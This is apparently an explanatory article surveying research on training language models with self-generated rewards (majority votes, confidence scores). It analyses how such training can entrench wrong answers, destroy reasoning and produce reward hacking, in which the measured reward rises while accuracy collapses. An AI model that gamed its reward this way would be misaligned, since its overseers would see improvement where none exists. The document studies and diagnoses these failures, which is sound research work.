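# Detecting False Consensus and Reward Hacking in Language Models Trained on Their Own Answers

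## How can a model be trained on its own answers, and what can go wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a problem, a program gives the response a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In mathematics the reward usually comes from checking the final answer against an answer key. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, uses a typical rule, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the key and −1 if it doesn't.

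Answer keys take time and money to write, and nobody can write them for unsolved problems. Since spring 2025, several research groups have tried to train models without them. In self-rewarded reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities rather than from an answer key. Benchmark scores often rise, sometimes by a lot, but they can rise even as the model settles on wrong answers to some problems, loses variety in its outputs or stops reasoning. Researchers therefore need ways to tell these outcomes apart. Most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters doing mathematics, and it may not apply to larger models or to subjects without short, checkable answers.

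### One training step without a key

The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025). In an invented example problem, a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the task is to find its original price. The right answer is $100. A tempting wrong answer is $96, found by adding 20% of $80 back on.

The model first writes eight complete responses, called rollouts, to the same problem. It picks each token (a word or word fragment) with some randomness, so the rollouts differ. Suppose five of them end in 100, two in 96 and one in 64. A program extracts these final answers and counts them. The most frequent one, 100, becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that training treats as correct. Papers call this a majority vote, but *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it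 is a plurality rule, because the most frequent answer wins even with far less than half the votes. Each rollout that matches the pseudo-label then gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

To turn rewards into an update, TTRL mostly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper on mathematical language models. GRPO compares each reward with the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

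$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Here the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48. The five rollouts that ended in 100 each get an advantage of about +0.77, and the other three get about −1.29. The update makes the tokens of the first five more probable and those of the other three less probable. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the decisive step of a solution receives the same credit as the filler around it. If a rollout reached 100 through two mistakes that cancelled out, the update would reinforce both.

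If five rollouts instead end in 96 and two in 100, the procedure is the same. The five wrong rollouts get +0.77 each, the two right ones get −1.29 each, and the next vote on this problem is more likely to be 96 again. This is the simplest case of sharpening, in which probability moves toward answers the model already preferred.

If all eight rollouts end in 96, every reward is 1, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. The same thing happens under an answer key, and the DAPO recipe discards such groups for that reason. But eight identical wrong answers appear in the training record as the lowest possible reward under a key and as a perfect score under a vote. The model then keeps giving the wrong answer to that problem unless updates from other problems happen to change it. Later variants of TTRL don't easily avoid this because, according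 to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most of them still base their labels or confidence estimates on how often an answer occurs.

### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

A second family of methods skips the vote and computes a confidence reward from the model's token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues use a quantity they call self-certainty. For a rollout of T tokens it is

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

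where p_t holds the model's probabilities for the next token at position t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions lie. A model with no idea what comes next has a p_t close to U and scores near zero, while a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token scores high. The score simply takes the place of r_i in the advantage formula. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several relatives, including low token entropy (the model's average uncertainty about the next token) and the plain probability of the whole response.

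Voting needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare. Confidence rewards don't, as *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) stresses for its own variant, so they also work on computer code or free text. If eight rollouts all end in 96, voting produces no signal, but their confidence scores still differ, so training keeps favoring whichever rollout the model found most predictable. Because these scores depend on a response's wording as well as its answer, a model can raise them in ways that wouldn't work under voting, such as repeating itself.

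Self-certainty and voting gave similar results in one direct comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 others. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with self-certainty, and to 63.6% with either voting or the real answer key.

### What TTRL achieved

Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Pass@1 is the average probability that a single rollout is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. Voting accuracy, or maj@k, is the share of problems for which the most frequent of k answers is correct. These measures can differ sharply for the same model. If a model answers the coat problem with 96 five times in eight and with 100, the correct answer, twice in eight, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.25. Its pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or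 about 0.90, but the most frequent answer over many rollouts will nearly always be 96.

Zuo and colleagues' main results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and two sets of American competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC. They scored the model both with greedy decoding, where it always takes the most probable next token, and by averaging over 16 sampled responses per question. The averaged results also include GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

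| Benchmark | Greedy decoding, before and after (%) | Sampled pass@1, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 → 43.3 | 12.9 → 40.2 |
| AMC | 38.6 → 67.5 | 35.6 → 68.1 |
| MATH-500 | 50.6 → 84.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | – | 29.1 → 27.7 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the greedy result there rose from five solved to thirteen. The gain seems repeatable, because the project's code repository, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), lists three further runs that ended at 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%. Other model families gained less. On AIME, Llama-3.1-8B went from 4.6% to 10.0% and Mistral-Nemo dropped from 0.8% to zero, though Mistral-Nemo gained about ten percentage points on MATH-500.

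The original model's voting accuracy does not cap the gains, even though its votes supply the first labels. On AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished with an average accuracy more than 20 points above its initial voting accuracy. When Zuo and colleagues trained that model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest. They take this as a sign that the method depends on what the model already knows.

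### Why wrong labels can still teach

The AIME result is puzzling because at the start of training the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues' main explanation is that a wrong label can still give most rollouts the correct reward. Suppose 96, a wrong answer, wins the coat vote with just two rollouts out of eight, and the other six give six different wrong answers. Those six get a reward of 0, as they would have if the label had been correct. Label accuracy (the share of problems whose pseudo-label is correct) is zero in this example, but reward accuracy (the share of rollouts that get the reward the correct answer would have given them) is 75%. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". On AIME they measured a reward accuracy of 92% alongside the label accuracy of 37%, and the untrained model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its rollouts.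 They add that reinforcement learning tolerates some noise in its rewards, and that TTRL repeats the vote during training, so the labels can improve along with the model.

The 92% is calculated correctly, but it overstates the quality of the training signal. On a problem with a wrong pseudo-label, every rollout that the update makes more likely is wrong. GRPO also gives extra weight to rare rewards. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the advantage of a rewarded rollout as the square root of the ratio of unrewarded to rewarded rollouts. With two rewarded and six unrewarded rollouts, that is about 1.73 for each rewarded rollout, against −0.58 for each unrewarded one. So half of the total advantage, in absolute value, goes to reinforcing the wrong answer, 96, even though three quarters of the rewards are accurate.

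Lucky Hit also stops helping as the rollouts converge. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives five answers of 96, two of 100 and one of 64, only the 64 is rewarded correctly, so reward accuracy is one in eight. Lucky Hit explains why most wrong answers are marked wrong early in training, but it explains much less about where the new right answers come from. Some presumably come from the problems that the vote labels correctly. Others may come from general habits, such as finishing a solution within the length limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

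### Test questions or a separate set

TTRL trains a model on the same benchmark questions that are later used to test it. The model isn't given the correct answers, but it goes over the 30 AIME questions 80 times before the final test, so its score shows how well it has adapted to those questions. Zuo and colleagues also tested each trained model on the benchmarks it had not trained on and found gains there too, which is evidence against pure memorization. Still, the scores in the table aren't directly comparable to those of a model seeing the questions for the first time.

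The alternative is to train on an unlabelled set and test on different problems. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, did this with the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a majority-vote reward. On two of their training sets, the model's best scores roughly matched those from training with an answer key. On the third and hardest, DAPO's collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell badly.

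When they trained on the 30 AIME questions themselves, they saw no such fall. They conjecture that with a small set, the model's answers soon agree on every question, so the advantages fall to zero and the model stops changing. On this account, a large set keeps producing new disagreements, which push the model toward consistency even if accuracy suffers. If they are right, stability in test-time training is weak evidence that the same reward is safe on a large dataset.

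### Four different failures

Papers tend to use the word "collapse" for several things that call for different tests.

In a false consensus, most rollouts for a problem agree on a wrong answer. This can happen before any training, as with a model that already prefers 96. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in pseudo-labels into two parts. The first is chance error from drawing too few rollouts, which more rollouts reduce. The second arises when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and more rollouts then make the vote for that answer more decisive. Wang and colleagues conclude that this second kind of error generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

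A model loses diversity when its answers to the same problem become more alike, whether or not they are correct. In the extreme case, called consensus collapse, nearly all rollouts give the same answer. Pass@1 is then high if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, pass@k falls along with pass@1 because extra attempts repeat the mistake. Ordinary training with an answer key can also reduce diversity. DAPO reports that entropy dropped quickly in its first runs and that responses to some problems were nearly identical. Low diversity alone is therefore poor evidence of a false consensus.

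A model has lost its reasoning when it no longer works through the problem, or when it writes steps that have no bearing on its answer. Its final answers can stay correct for a while, at least on familiar questions. Voting or checking against an answer key would not detect the change, because both methods use only the final answer.

Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to stand for. A model that gave 96 in all eight rollouts from the start has a false consensus, but it hasn't hacked the reward, because its reward never rose. Moving from five rollouts ending in 100 to eight reduces diversity, but this isn't reward hacking either, because accuracy rises with the reward. In Shafayat and colleagues' long run on the DAPO problems, these failures occurred together. The model began writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final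 answer, almost regardless of the question. Held-out accuracy collapsed just as the training reward jumped, so the reward alone would have made this look like the best point in the run.

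## Why does rewarding agreement strengthen wrong answers as well as right ones?

A majority vote rewards the most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct. He and colleagues used this to derive a formula for how far one update moves the model, and then a theorem about where repeated updates end up. Both assume that the model trains on only one problem.

### The formula for one update

The derivation starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning:

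$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the model's distribution over complete responses y, r is the reward, and π_ref is a reference version of the model. The KL term is a penalty that grows as π moves away from π_ref. β sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

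This maximization has a known solution. The new probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to 1. Under a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for responses that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. So the majority responses get a factor of e^(1/β), the others get a factor of 1, and then the rescaling takes place. If p is the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer, the result is

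$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

One update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), whatever the odds were before. With β = 1, that factor is about 2.72. The factor is above 1 for every positive β, and the formula's only inputs are p and β, so the majority answer always gains, whether it is right or wrong.

### Problem A

Suppose that on some problem, call it problem A, a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45 and the correct answer with probability 0.35. The remaining 0.20 is spread over various other mistakes. If the wrong answer wins every vote and β = 1, three full updates do the following:

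| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The average reward equals the "wrong majority answer" column, so it rises at every step, from 0.45 to 0.94, while pass@1 falls from 0.35 to 0.04 and pass@8 falls from about 0.97 to 0.26. If the correct answer had started at 0.45 and the wrong one at 0.35, the average reward would be the same at every step, but pass@1 would rise from 0.45 to 0.94.

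The update shrinks the probability of every losing answer by the same factor, so the correct answer stays 1.75 times as likely as all the other losing answers combined. But that difference becomes very hard to see in a sample of eight rollouts.

The table also assumes that after each update, the new model becomes the reference for the next one, as in He and colleagues' derivation. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model and the same answer kept winning, the best distribution would be the same every time, and problem A would stop at 0.69. Even then, a wrong majority would make the correct answer less likely than it was at the start.

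Real training steps are much smaller than those in the table. He and colleagues make one gradient update per vote, which moves the model only part of the way to the optimum. Their default runs don't use a KL penalty, so β has no literal value in them. But when the reference moves along with the model, the penalty only measures the distance covered in the latest update, so it limits step size, roughly as a small learning rate does. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

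### Where repeated updates lead

He and colleagues prove that p, the probability that the model gives its initial majority answer, converges to 1 under two assumptions. The first is a stable majority, meaning that every vote picks the same answer as the first vote. The second is effective learning, meaning that every step raises p.

According to the theorem, convergence is geometric, and each step eventually multiplies the gap 1 − p by e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 for β = 1. In problem A the gap goes from 0.55 to 0.31, 0.14 and 0.06, and the ratio of successive values is already close to that factor.

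As worded, the effective-learning assumption is too weak for this conclusion. A sequence such as 0.45, 0.50, 0.525, 0.5375, in which each gain is half the last, rises forever but never passes 0.55. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the point the full update would reach. The rate of convergence then depends on that fraction. If each step covers 1% of the distance and β = 1, a small gap takes about 110 steps to halve.

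The stronger condition can also fail late in training. With eight rollouts and p = 0.99, about 92% of groups are unanimous, and the model learns nothing from a unanimous group under GRPO. This hardly affects the practical conclusion, because by then the model almost never gives another answer.

To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The leading answers began with 7% to 15% of the rollouts and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. An answer can therefore come to dominate even if it starts with far less than half the votes.

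On one problem in these runs, the majority share rose from 12.7% to 99.8%, an average increase in the odds of about 18% per step. At that rate, problem A would need about 18 steps to get to the point it reaches in three steps in the table.

The idealized update multiplies the probability of every response that reaches the majority answer by the same factor, so the relative probabilities of those responses don't change. A model could therefore come to give the same wrong answer every time, while someone inspecting its outputs still sees many different derivations of it.

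### When the majority is not stable

With few rollouts, the winner of the vote can change from step to step, so when updates are large, luck in the first few votes can decide the outcome. In problem A, the correct answer wins about 38% of votes held among eight rollouts, if ties are broken at random and the other mistakes are all different. If it wins the first vote and the model makes a full update with β = 1, its probability rises to 0.59, the wrong answer's probability falls to 0.28, and the same mechanism favors the correct answer from then on.

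With small steps, a lucky vote moves the model only slightly, and later votes will probably undo it. The outcome therefore depends on the average over many votes, and in problem A the wrong answer wins about 62% of them. *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem for this averaged case. It replaces the reward from each sampled vote with its expected value and shows that the model converges to whichever answer was most probable at the start. The theorem covers any finite number of answers and any group of two or more rollouts, and it doesn't assume that the same answer wins every vote.

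The central step of the proof is to swap the counts of two answers. When a less probable answer outnumbers the most probable one in a group of rollouts, swapping their counts gives a more likely group. In problem A, for example, a group with five wrong answers and three correct ones is more likely than a group with five correct and three wrong, by a factor of (0.45/0.35)², or about 1.65. Every group that favors the less probable answer therefore has a more likely counterpart that favors the most probable one, so the most probable answer always has the higher expected reward and its advantage keeps growing.

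Chen and colleagues exclude the actual, randomly sampled process from their theorem. Together, the two results suggest that when steps are small, the answer the model initially favors usually wins. Another answer can overtake it while the two are close, but the chance of that shrinks quickly as the gap grows. Adding a term that rewards variety can change this behavior, but a weak term may not be enough. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) finds that, with a weak term, a simplified model still settles on its initial favorite from nearly every starting point.

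### Why more rollouts don't help

An obvious response to unreliable votes is to collect more of them. In terms of Wang and colleagues' two-part split of voting error, this reduces the chance error, which they call finite-rollout variation, but not the error from a wrong favorite, which they call population-majority bias. They also put a bound on the chance error. Let ρ be the probability that a single rollout is correct, and suppose the problem has only two possible answers, so that the model's most probable answer is wrong whenever ρ is below one half. For m rollouts, the bound is

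$$P(\text{vote differs from most probable answer}) \le \exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

This expression bounds the chance that the pseudo-label differs from the model's most probable answer, and the bound shrinks with more rollouts. More rollouts therefore help when that answer is correct. When it is wrong, they lower the bound on the chance of a correct pseudo-label, which only an unrepresentative sample can produce.

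When ρ = 0.4, the upper bound on the chance of a correct label is exp(−0.32), or about 0.73, with 16 rollouts and exp(−1.28), or about 0.28, with 64. Both bounds are loose, and the exact chances, with ties broken at random, are about 21% and 5%. A single rollout would give the correct label 40% of the time, so on this problem the additional 63 rollouts make the label much less likely to be correct.

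Under the sharpening formula, each win for the wrong answer lowers the chance that a later vote will correct it. If the wrong answer wins at ρ = 0.4 and the model makes one full update with β = 1, ρ drops to about 0.20, and the bound for 16 rollouts falls from 0.73 to 0.05.

Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, and the larger groups gave less erratic labels and smoother training. When they trained the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, nearly all the labels were wrong from the beginning, yet the majority share rose toward 1 and accuracy fell to zero. The rise in agreement is more striking than the fall in accuracy, because the model had averaged only 0.8% on that benchmark. These runs used a different update from TTRL's, one that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but the analysis of the vote doesn't depend on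 the update.

The assumption of two possible answers is a serious restriction in mathematics, where a problem can have many wrong answers. A correct answer with a probability of 0.30 will win nearly every large vote if the other 0.70 is spread thinly across many wrong answers, even though ρ is below one half. For problem A, with ρ = 0.35 and 64 rollouts, the bound would limit the correct answer's chance of winning to about 6%, but the real chance is around 18%.

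Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a version for any number of answers. If the leading wrong answer has probability u and the correct answer has probability v, then

$$P(\text{correct answer wins}) \le \left(1 - (\sqrt{u} - \sqrt{v})^2\right)^m$$

For problem A, this gives 0.67 with 64 rollouts and less than 0.002 with 1,024. The number of rollouts needed now depends on the gap between the two leading answers, and a small gap requires many. The conclusion for a wrong majority is the same as before.

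Li and Long also measured how often this happens by drawing nine responses per problem on MATH-500, without any training. A wrong answer beat the correct one on 28.4% of problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but still lost on about 6.6% of all problems. On those problems, training on the vote would suppress an answer the model could already find. On most of the other problems where a wrong answer won, the correct answer never appeared in the nine responses, so there was less to suppress. The totals are probably somewhat high for these models, because Li and Long cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and nine responses leave some room for chance.

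### Confidence rewards

A similar argument applies to a confidence reward, which involves no vote. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the response's probability under the original model, which is also the reference. Substituting this reward into the general solution gives a new distribution proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β, as Chen and colleagues note. With β = 1, every probability is squared and then rescaled. Three responses with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 would move to about 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11. Repeating this twice more, each time starting from the model's current probabilities, would raise the first to 0.88. As with voting, the most probable response becomes more probable whether or not it is correct.

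A confidence reward favors the most probable *response*, while a vote favors the most probable *answer*. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through six different solutions, each with probability 0.10, and a wrong answer through one solution with probability 0.40. A large vote would nearly always pick the correct answer, because its total probability is 0.60. Squaring each solution's probability gives the correct answer 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and the wrong one 0.16, so after rescaling the wrong answer has about 73% of the probability. A confidence reward can therefore turn a correct majority into a wrong one, which the idealized voting update can't do.

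He et al. offer a more general argument that covers several confidence rewards. If a more probable response always earns a higher reward, each update widens the ratio between the probabilities of more and less probable responses, and the process reinforces itself. They describe this as a proof sketch and exclude self-certainty, because an improbable response can still consist of tokens chosen from very uneven distributions.

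The same difficulty affects rewards that average over tokens. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each make a response with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, while a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each make one of about 1 in 38,000. The longer response is far less probable, but its average confidence per token is higher, so an averaged reward scores it higher. Such rewards plausibly make output more confident in general, but the sketch doesn't establish which response will become dominant.

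The experimental support is better than the proof. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident but didn't change whether its greedy answer was correct. Two problems went from wrong to right. In both, the highest-scoring rollout was usually correct even before the greedy answer was, so the reward already tended to favor the correct answer. One problem went from right to wrong, and there the highest-scoring rollout kept switching between correct and incorrect. The evidence is limited to 25 problems and one small model, but the three exceptions fit the idea that training reinforces whatever the reward favors most consistently.

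### What the single-problem argument leaves out

A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one problem also changes its answers to others. The theorems omit this effect, so they wrongly predict that average accuracy can never exceed the initial voting accuracy. If every problem were isolated and every majority stable, training would leave the model correct on exactly those problems where its first vote was correct. But in Zuo and colleagues' original TTRL experiments, average accuracy rose above the initial voting accuracy.

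The prediction also fails in the other direction. After Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the model solved about 90% of the problems that its initial vote had gotten right, along with some that the vote had gotten wrong. So training lost some correct majorities that should have been safe. Some of the new successes must have come from improvement on other problems or from votes that changed during training, and He and colleagues found cases where training on a wrongly answered problem corrected a different one.

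Damage can spread between problems too. In another test, He and colleagues collected eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards according to the initial votes, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, as the formula predicts for a fixed label, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. The formula does not explain this drop, because sharpening each training problem in isolation would not have changed the answers to benchmark questions. Part of the damage may have come from making so many updates on outdated rollouts.

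## What can a rising average accuracy hide?

A benchmark score is an average over problems. If the same problems count equally before and after training, the score can rise even when the model gets much worse at some of them, as long as the total gains on the others are larger. The model may also have stopped producing some correct answers it used to find, or gotten worse at other tasks, and the score may be about to fall.

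A rise in average accuracy can hide only a limited amount of loss. If the average goes from m₀ to m₁, the losses, averaged over all problems, can't exceed the smaller of m₀ and 1 − m₁. That limit can still be large. A model that solves 50 of 100 problems before training and 60 afterward could have lost 40 of the original 50 and gained all 50 that it failed before.

### A benchmark with two problems

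In problem A from the previous section, the leading wrong answer starts at 0.45 and the correct answer at 0.35. Suppose a benchmark consists of A and a problem B, whose correct answer starts at 0.60. If the leading answer wins every vote, full updates with β = 1 do the following:

| Full updates | Pass@1 on A | Pass@1 on B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.475 | 1.00 |
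| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.504 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.502 | 0.72 |

Mean pass@1 rises by almost three points while the model goes from sometimes right to almost always wrong on A. Before training, 16 attempts at A would almost certainly have included the correct answer, but after three updates the chance that they would is about 45%.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first update, and the mean falls slightly in the third. With more updates, both averages approach 0.50, because the vote is right on one of the two problems and training makes each vote nearly unanimous. The rise also depends on the starting numbers. If the correct answer to A had started at 0.44 instead of 0.35, with fewer miscellaneous mistakes, the mean would have started at 0.52 and fallen.

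### Correct answers that disappear from the samples

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that looks much like this. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with a majority-vote reward on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Pass@1 rose from 12.4% to 49.5%, but pass@32 after training was only 50.0%.

Those two percentages nearly determine what happened on each problem. The model gave 32 responses to each of 40 problems, and 633 of the 1,280 responses were correct. All 633 came from 20 problems, which had 640 responses in total. So the model was right almost every time on those 20 problems and never right on the other 20.

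The same model trained with the answer key reached a pass@32 of 95.0%, or 38 of the 40 problems. This compares two trained models, so some of the 18-problem gap may come from what one model learned from the key rather than what the other lost through voting. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain without some loss of correct answers.

Not all of Shen and colleagues' runs have such a gap:

| Model and problems | Pass@1 before (%) | Pass@1 after voting (%) | Pass@32 after voting (%) | Pass@32 after training with a key (%) |
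|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC23 | 12.4 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC23 | 46.1 | 56.1 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 14.0 | 20.2 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 370 problems from MATH-500 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 93.0 | 93.2 |

Pass@1 rose in all four runs, but the size of the rise did not predict the gap in pass@32. The run with the largest rise had almost no gap, while the run with the second-largest rise had the worst gap.

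### Sorting problems by what happened to them

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) claim that a rising average accuracy can hide losses. They ran TTRL on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. Each vote used 64 responses, and each update used 32 of them.

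They tracked the share of correct responses to each problem. A problem's initial accuracy is the average of this share over the first three checkpoints (saved states of the model during training), and its final accuracy is the average over the last five. They then sorted the problems into six categories. The last two columns give the share of MATH-500 problems in each category.

| Category | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
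|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 0.7 | at least 0.6 | 2.8 | 63.0 |
| Degraded | at least 0.5 | more than 0.2 below initial | 53.8 | 13.8 |
| Marginal degraded | 0.15 to 0.7 | more than 0.15 below initial | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Marginal stable | 0.15 to 0.7 | anything higher than that | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Learned | below 0.15 | at least 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Always wrong | below 0.15 | below 0.5 | 36.4 | 20.2 |

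(The 0.4% entries are what the other five categories leave over.)

Lin and colleagues pooled the three models' results on AIME 2025 and MATH-500 and counted 44.5% of problems as stably right, 0.7% as learned and 21.6% as degraded, or about 31 degraded problems for each learned one. They called the headline gains "largely an illusion of learning" and argued that sharpening on problems the model could already solve hides the damage. They also built a remedy, TTRL-Guard, and proposed an early warning, the flip rate, which measures how often pseudo-labels change between steps.

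The share of problems that get worse varies widely between models. On MATH-500, Lin and colleagues class 53.8% of problems as degraded for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which has 0.4% learned and 74.4% stably right. They attribute the difference to difficulty, with damage peaking when problems are moderately hard for the model. Llama gets almost everything wrong on AIME 2025, so it has few correct answers there that could degrade, while Qwen3-4B's majority answer is correct from the start on most of MATH-500.

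Since MATH-500 has 500 problems and AIME 2025 has 30, the pooled percentages mostly reflect MATH-500. Counting each problem once per model gives 1,590 cases, of which 21.6%, or about 343, degraded. Llama on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of these, and without that model the degraded share would be about 7%. Most of the degraded cases therefore come from one run, or one set of runs, of the smallest model.

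### The Llama figures don't add up

In Lin and colleagues' results table, Llama's pass@1 on MATH-500 rises from 43.9% to 52.1%. Those two scores alone could hide a loss of up to 43.9 points. But gains elsewhere must offset any hidden loss, and the category data contain almost no gains.

Lin and colleagues also give the average change in accuracy within each category. Multiplying this change by the category's share of the benchmark gives its effect on the overall average. The last column of the next table shows the most each category could contribute to final accuracy. For example, degraded problems start with an accuracy of at most 1 and lose 0.63 on average, so their final accuracy averages at most 0.37. They make up 53.8% of the benchmark, so they contribute at most 19.9 percentage points.

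| Category | Share (%) | Average change | Effect on the overall average (points) | Most it can contribute at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | 2.8 | −0.04 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| Degraded | 53.8 | −0.63 | −33.9 | 19.9 |
| Marginal degraded | 6.4 | −0.31 | −2.0 | 2.5 |
| Marginal stable | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Learned | 0.2 | +0.76 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always wrong | 36.4 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

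The category data imply that average accuracy fell by about 36 points, to at most about 31%. This upper limit is loose because it assumes that every degraded problem started at 100%. If the initial average was near the untrained model's 43.9%, a fall of 36 points would leave about 8%.

The results table lists 52.1%. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, since four responses to each of 500 problems give a standard error of about one point at most. Rounding in the "always wrong" row can't explain it either, because the ceiling would still be only about 44% if all those problems ended just below 0.5. The two sets of figures therefore can't describe the same checkpoint measured in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B shows a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, with a ceiling of about 72% against a reported 81.0%.

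What went wrong is a matter of conjecture. The results table may use each run's best checkpoint, while the categories use the last five. That would also fit a puzzle about AMC, where the text describes Llama's pass@1 dropping irreversibly but the table has it rising from 20.6% to 31.3%. (A drop from an even higher peak would fit too.)

The categories may also come from a single bad run. Lin and colleagues say they averaged their metrics over five runs, but every MATH-500 share in the category data equals a whole number of problems out of 500, as it would in a single run. If one run ended at 31%, the other four would have to average about 57% to produce the reported 52.1%, which is plausible.

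Another possible explanation is that the categories measure something other than the number of correct responses, such as whether the vote was correct. The paper defines another quantity, the match rate, in two different ways. But if the vote was right on at most 31% of problems, about 31% of the responses to the remaining problems would have to be correct for pass@1 to reach 52.1%. Lin and colleagues put the correct answer at 3.3% of responses once the votes have settled, so this explanation doesn't seem sufficient by itself.

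Separate evidence supports the results table. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with TTRL on MATH-500, and accuracy rose from 40.3% to 57.4%, measured at the final checkpoint with 32 responses per problem. Their training settings differed, so this isn't a replication. But both this gain and their finding, described earlier, that about 90% of the initially correct majorities survived training are hard to reconcile with the idea that more than half of the benchmark normally degrades.

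The degradation is also hard to explain with the sharpening formula. A degraded problem starts with at least half of its responses correct, so the correct answer should usually win the vote and, according to the formula, become more common. Lin and colleagues describe a wrong answer gradually beating the correct one on the same problem, but that explanation works best for problems like A, where the correct answer starts behind. If 269 correct majorities really collapsed, most of the damage probably came from updates on other problems.

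### What counts as learning

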